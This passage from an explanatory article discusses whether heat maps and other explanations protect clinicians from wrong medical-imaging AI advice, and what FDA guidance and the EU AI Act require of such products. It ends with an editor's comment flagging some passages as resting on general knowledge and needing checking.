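AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the best recent result for heat maps, from an experiment with manipulated AI advice. Junior radiologists made an error by following the AI in 41.7% of the manipulated cases when they saw the advice alone, and in 20.0% when they also saw a heat map. Among the most experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 30.0% to about one in six. If this result holds up, it is the kind of help that the Michigan trial did not find.

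These results warrant caution. The percentages are consistent with 60 decisions per group, which would mean the juniors' errors fell from 25 to 12. The readers also appear to have worked with the plain advice first and the heat maps later, so some may have grown suspicious of the AI before they used the maps. Finally, a manipulated case may leave more obvious traces on a map than a natural error does. Chapagai and colleagues found that maps for a network's own false alarms looked much like those for its correct findings. Even with the heat maps, about one in five manipulated cases misled the readers.

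Other new studies mostly repeat the older pattern, in which clinicians like explanations but are not protected by them from wrong AI advice. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a marked box combined with a written report highest. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten specialists staged lung cancers with simulated AI advice. Every type of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system. They said the explanations would help them confirm or challenge its advice, but that does not establish whether they would challenge it when it was wrong. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a simulation with lung scans, examined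 behaviour instead and found that neither the type of AI output nor an introductory tutorial significantly changed the radiologists' assessments.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested explanations of a model's uncertainty rather than of its predictions. Five experts classified blood cells using a model that reported its uncertainty, and they agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it for wrong predictions with high uncertainty. It did not bring the same improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where clinicians get no other warning of the error.

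Measured over-reliance on AI also depends on who decides the right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured it in arthritis grading. Judged by the original labels for all 50 images, participants accepted a wrong AI answer in 15.6% of trials. The researchers then had radiologists label the images independently and kept the 27 with a clear answer. Over-reliance fell to 7.8%, partly because the ambiguous images were gone and partly because, on some of the others, the AI had been right and the original label wrong. Experiments that take their correct answers from a public dataset may therefore count some of clinicians' sensible decisions as over-reliance.

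In all the remaining cases of over-reliance, the AI had missed real disease and the participant agreed with it. Explanations may be least useful for these errors, because a box or written justification usually accompanies a finding, and the AI had reported none. In the ChestAId experiment, 10 of 48 physicians found a hiatus hernia on an X-ray that the tool had called normal.

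## What regulators and hospitals ask to see

Researchers showed the clinicians in those experiments heat maps, boxes and sentences, but a hospital that buys imaging software may get none of these. From January 2016 to October 2023, the FDA cleared 104 AI products that help doctors find, diagnose or prioritise disease on medical images. According to the products' public summaries, most came without any explanation of their answers.

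### Explanations in products on sale

What the clinician sees depends largely on the kind of product. Triage tools, which made up 59% of the 104, flag suspicious scans so a radiologist reads them sooner. Detection products mark the image, and diagnosis products give a score or category.

The shortage of explanations comes partly from how the FDA classifies products. Its definition of a triage tool excludes marks that show where the finding is, so a vendor that added a box around the finding would be selling a different kind of product and would probably need different evidence. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull, for example, were triage tools.

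Products that offered an explanation usually marked a location. Five described the finding in words such as "round", five gave a measurement such as its size, and one showed similar images from its training data. None offered counterfactual images.

Even these counts are on the high side, because they include anything that might help a clinician understand the output. The box drawn by a detection product is its answer. It shows where the software found a nodule, but not whether the software responded to the nodule's edge, its brightness or a rib crossing it. A measurement of 2 centimetres doesn't explain the software's answer either. The counts also don't measure whether an explanation faithfully reflects how the software reached its answer.

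The market has grown a good deal since 2023. The FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, 295 of them in that year, according to PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026). The source is a vendor's press release, and its total includes devices that don't read images. It doesn't count how many devices provide explanations, so the share of newer imaging products that do is unclear.

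### The evidence in an FDA submission

Most imaging AI falls into the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. To sell such a product, a manufacturer usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market by comparing the two products' intended use, technology, safety and effectiveness. If no comparable product exists, the conditions the FDA sets when it authorizes the first one also apply to similar products that follow. Neither route has a general rule that the software must explain its answers.

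The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is the best public guide to the evidence the agency wants. It isn't binding and won't be once finalised, because FDA guidance generally only makes recommendations. The agency listed finalising it as a second-tier goal in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but has since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

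In its draft, the FDA first asks for standalone performance, meaning how accurate the software is without a clinician. It generally recommends an external test, with images from hospitals that supplied none of the training images, and suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate.

The FDA also describes shortcuts in its draft, though it doesn't use the word. A model may learn features of a particular scanner or hospital, or the ruler that doctors place next to a suspected melanoma before photographing it. The draft says such a cue is particularly hard to find if it also appears in the test images. It describes safeguards such as representative data, separate test sites and results for each group of patients, but doesn't ask manufacturers to search a model's internal activity for the cue.

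Results for each group matter because software can perform well on average but badly for one group. Suppose a test includes 200 patients with a disease, 180 scanned on one manufacturer's machine and 20 on another's. If the software detects the disease in 171 of the first group and 12 of the second, it finds 91.5% of cases overall but only 60% on the second machine. The draft calls for separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, among other things. However, it doesn't require each group to be large enough for a firm conclusion unless the manufacturer makes a claim about that group. With 12 detected out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so a reviewer could see signs of a problem without knowing how serious it is.

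### Reader studies and the missing comparison

If software is meant to help a clinician decide, the main evidence is typically a reader study, in which clinicians interpret images with and without the product. This is much better evidence than asking them whether they like it. With $R$ readers, a common way to measure the benefit is the average change in AUROC:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(\text{AUROC}_{r,\text{with}}-\text{AUROC}_{r,\text{without}}\big)$$

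Suppose one radiologist improves from 0.80 to 0.86, a second improves from 0.84 to 0.87, and a third stays at 0.88. The average gain is (0.06 + 0.03 + 0) / 3 = 0.03. The analysis then has to allow for chance in the choice of both readers and images, since the gain might have been smaller with other radiologists or other images.

If the product shows a score and a heat map, the gain of 0.03 is their combined effect. The study could succeed because of the score even if the map contributed nothing or did slight harm. To measure the map's contribution, the manufacturer would need a third reading with the score but not the map. The FDA describes reader studies as comparing clinicians working with the device to clinicians working without it, which leaves out that third reading.

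An average gain can also hide over-reliance on the software's wrong answers. A manufacturer could use data it already has to report clinicians' accuracy separately for the images its software got wrong. That would show regulators and hospitals how well clinicians reject bad advice.

### Heat maps as part of the product

The draft does address explanations in an appendix on transparency. The FDA says that explanation tools and visualisations can increase users' confidence in a model's output but could "significantly mislead users" if manufacturers don't design and validate them well. It therefore recommends "appropriate testing". This is sensible because it treats a heat map as a part of the product that needs its own evidence. But the testing could be anything from a questionnaire to a trial that gives users deliberately wrong advice, and those would produce very different results.

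The draft seems less cautious about trust. It cites research in which suitable transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and other research in which a model card, a short standard summary of a model, increased trust. Willingness and trust could both rise without anyone getting better at spotting errors, as the trials with clinicians showed. The draft is stricter about devices that pose a significant clinical risk, for example because they perform badly in some patients. It states that telling users about such a risk may not be enough to control it.

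*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a separate set of principles that the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator published together in 2024, goes a little further towards explanation. It defines a model's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, and "explainability" as the degree to which a person can understand an account of that logic. It describes the logic as valuable to share when it is "available and easily understood", which is often not the case for a network with millions of weights. The principles are only considerations for good practice, so a manufacturer doesn't break any rule by ignoring them.

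### Why reviewable reasoning doesn't exempt image software

US law exempts some software from medical device rules partly because clinicians can check its reasoning. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a briefing for manufacturers, lists four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain other signals and patterns, such as a heart trace.
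2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software must meet all four criteria. An image classifier fails the first, and even a perfectly faithful explanation that every radiologist understood would satisfy only the fourth.

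In one FDA example, a program takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. If only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the program meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules. If the program also analyses the scan to produce the findings, it is a regulated device.

The difference is in the input. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the example of a report that mentions a BI-RADS category 4 lesion. The report counts as medical information, while the mammogram it describes is a medical image. Medical images also include pathology and dermatology pictures, and even an ordinary photograph if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

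The FDA's stated reason is mostly legal and historical, since the statute names images and the agency has regulated such software for many years. There may also be a good practical reason. A doctor can check a recommendation based on a guideline by reading the guideline, but an image score comes from a long calculation on pixel values, which a heat map doesn't let the doctor repeat.

The fourth condition also reflects a concern about over-reliance. The FDA says automated advice can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It considers both errors more likely in urgent situations, when people have little time to weigh other information. A tool that flags a brain bleed for immediate attention would therefore probably fail the fourth condition as well as the first.

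The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026, but the revision changed little for image classifiers. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, did not expect a major effect on traditional radiology AI. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reads the revision the same way and adds that online services that interpret images directly for consumers generally remain under FDA oversight too.

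The rules are less settled for newer systems that write reports or answer questions. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices built on generative AI (FDA, 2026).

### What European law adds

The European Union applies two sets of rules. One, the Medical Device Regulation, requires clinical evidence, instructions for use and monitoring after sale. Software that informs a diagnosis generally also needs review by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before they go on sale. The regulation does not specifically require software to explain individual answers.

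The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need third-party review. Under Article 13, developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any information the system can provide to help explain its output, but only "where applicable".

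Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the system's design must allow the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It must also help them stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require any particular one. A developer could plausibly comply by providing a well-tested score, clear instructions and a reject button.

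These duties did not yet apply to medical devices at the end of 2026. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to another part of the Act, where Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly. Hospitals therefore can't assume that European law will soon give them better explanations.

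### Interpreting an output and inspecting a mechanism

Most of these rules concern whether users can make sense of an output, which is quite different from requiring disclosure of how the model works inside. Where the rules come close to requiring that, the information goes to inspectors.

| Source of the duty or advice | Who receives the information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| US draft guidance, on labelling | Hospitals and clinicians | The meaning of the output, test results and known limitations |
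| US draft guidance, on submissions | The FDA | The model's architecture, features, parameters and training method |
| US, Canadian and British principles | Users, patients and others | The model's logic, if available and easily understood |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital | The information it needs to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Annex VII | The notified body | The trained model itself, if other checks prove insufficient |

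In the second row, the FDA asks for a description of how the developer made the model, detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. The developer can provide this without knowing what the model learned. Because training is partly random, two models with identical descriptions could rely on different cues.

Annex VII, in the last row, goes further. It lets a notified body request access to the trained model, including its parameters, if it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to check that the system complies. With that access, its experts could switch off attention heads or search for internal features. But the Act doesn't require them to, and they couldn't work out how the model works just by reading its millions of weights.

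A hospital without access to a model's weights could still ask the vendor for test results that don't reveal trade secrets about the model's design. For example, the vendor could measure in-house how much the model's scores change when someone paints over the text on an X-ray, then share the numbers.

### Decisions that an explanation might have changed

There appears to be no public record of an FDA clearance, refusal, recall or safety notice in which an explanation or an analysis of a model's internals changed the decision. The audits described earlier report no such case either.

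The FDA publicly warned health care providers about how they used the output of triage software for blocked arteries in the brain, reminding them that these tools don't make a diagnosis and can't rule out a blockage. A clinician who assumes that no flag means no blockage makes the second kind of error described above. A heat map would not have helped, since the software highlights nothing when it raises no flag.

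The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that explanations never matter to these decisions. Submissions are largely confidential, and the public summaries leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An agency reviewer might ask about a strange heat map, and the manufacturer might retrain the model before clearance, without the public hearing of it. Developers may also drop a flawed model long before contacting a regulator.

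After a product goes on sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The FDA's quality rules also require them to look for the causes of defects. An engineer could use internal features or counterfactual images in such an investigation, but a public notice would probably mention only the fault and the software update. Researchers would need access to manufacturers' investigation files, or a regulator willing to publish anonymised cases, to find out how often engineers use these methods.

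### Monitoring by hospitals

The FDA recommends that manufacturers have a monitoring plan to catch any loss of performance after sale. If safe use depends on the hospital doing some of the monitoring, the labelling should describe the tools and how to use them.

The simplest method is to count outputs. Suppose a triage tool checks 2,000 head scans a month and normally flags 8% of them, or 160. If nothing has changed, chance alone would typically move that number by about 12:

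$$\sqrt{2000\times0.08\times0.92}\approx12$$

A month with 200 flags is more than three times that distance from the usual figure, so somebody should investigate. The count doesn't show whether the software has got worse or the hospital has had more patients with bleeds.

Counting flags can also miss a serious problem. If the 160 flags are normally 100 real bleeds and 60 false alarms, a new scanner might change this to 80 real bleeds and 80 false alarms. The total would stay the same while the tool missed 20 more patients a month. To notice this, the hospital has to compare the flags with the radiologists' final reports.

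This comparison can still make a program look better than it is, because radiologists who over-rely on the program will repeat its wrong answers in their reports. A hospital can reduce this problem by having some radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the program's output.

The hospital monitoring described in these sources, and in the earlier accounts of the Mayo Clinic and the American College of Radiology's advice, covers images, outputs, run counts and final diagnoses. None of it involves inspecting a model's internal activity, partly because vendors keep the weights and partly because there is less need to look inside if the outputs already show that something is wrong.

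Internal monitoring might be useful where the correct diagnosis isn't known for months or years, as with models that predict future cancer. A vendor could track whether new images activate the model's features in the usual proportions and warn the hospital if they don't. This would be an early sign that the images had changed, but it wouldn't prove that the predictions had become worse.

### Should validation come before explanation?

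American practice is close to what Marzyeh Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam recommended in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argued that hospitals and regulators should rely on thorough validation, both on the developer's own data and at other hospitals, and should be wary of requiring explainability for clinical use.

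A heat map shows only a location, so the clinician has to guess what mattered there and will tend to assume that the model used whatever a doctor would have used.

The explanation can also be wrong, so the clinician has two uncertain outputs to judge and no reliable way to tell whether the explanation holds for this patient. Ghassemi and colleagues compare AI with drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribed for decades on evidence of safety and benefit, without fully understanding how it works. But they see a role for explanations in development and auditing, where people can look for patterns over many images.

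The argument about individual patients has held up well. In most of the trials, explanations did little or nothing to protect clinicians from wrong advice, and Chapagai and colleagues found that a model's confidence identified false alarms better than its heat maps did.

The comparison with drugs is less convincing. A tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, whereas an image model's input changes with the scanner, the technician and the label in the corner of the image. A successful trial in Boston is therefore weaker evidence about a hospital in Hanoi than it would be for a drug. This is a good reason to validate models locally and repeatedly, a conclusion Ghassemi and colleagues could accept. It is also a reason to learn what a model relies on, because this can help people predict where it will fail next.

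Validation also misses any shortcut that works at every test site, and the word PORTABLE may be one. More validation helps only if someone finds images that show the cue without the disease, or the disease without the cue. An explanation may suggest which images to look for.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that explanations added to an opaque model are unreliable, but argued in 2019 that developers should instead build models people can follow, at least for high-stakes decisions. Rudin also disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate. AsymMirai, which Rudin helped develop, is a partial test of this, and its AUROC was about 0.05 lower than Mirai's. Nobody has measured whether radiologists catch enough errors with the map to make up the difference.

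The dispute is therefore mainly about what to show clinicians and what to require by law. Both sides would let developers use explanations to look for faults, as long as the developers then test what the explanations suggest.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: no pages were supplied on European law, on Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) or on Rudin (2019). Those passages rest on general knowledge and need checking against the texts, above all what became of the Commission's two proposals during 2026. Published replies to Ghassemi and colleagues are missing for the same reason. The statement that no public FDA decision turned on an explanation reflects the supplied pages, not a documented search of the recall databases. The figures for the 104 cleared products come from the McNamara, Yi and Lotter page, which was marked as background only and so is not named in the text. -->
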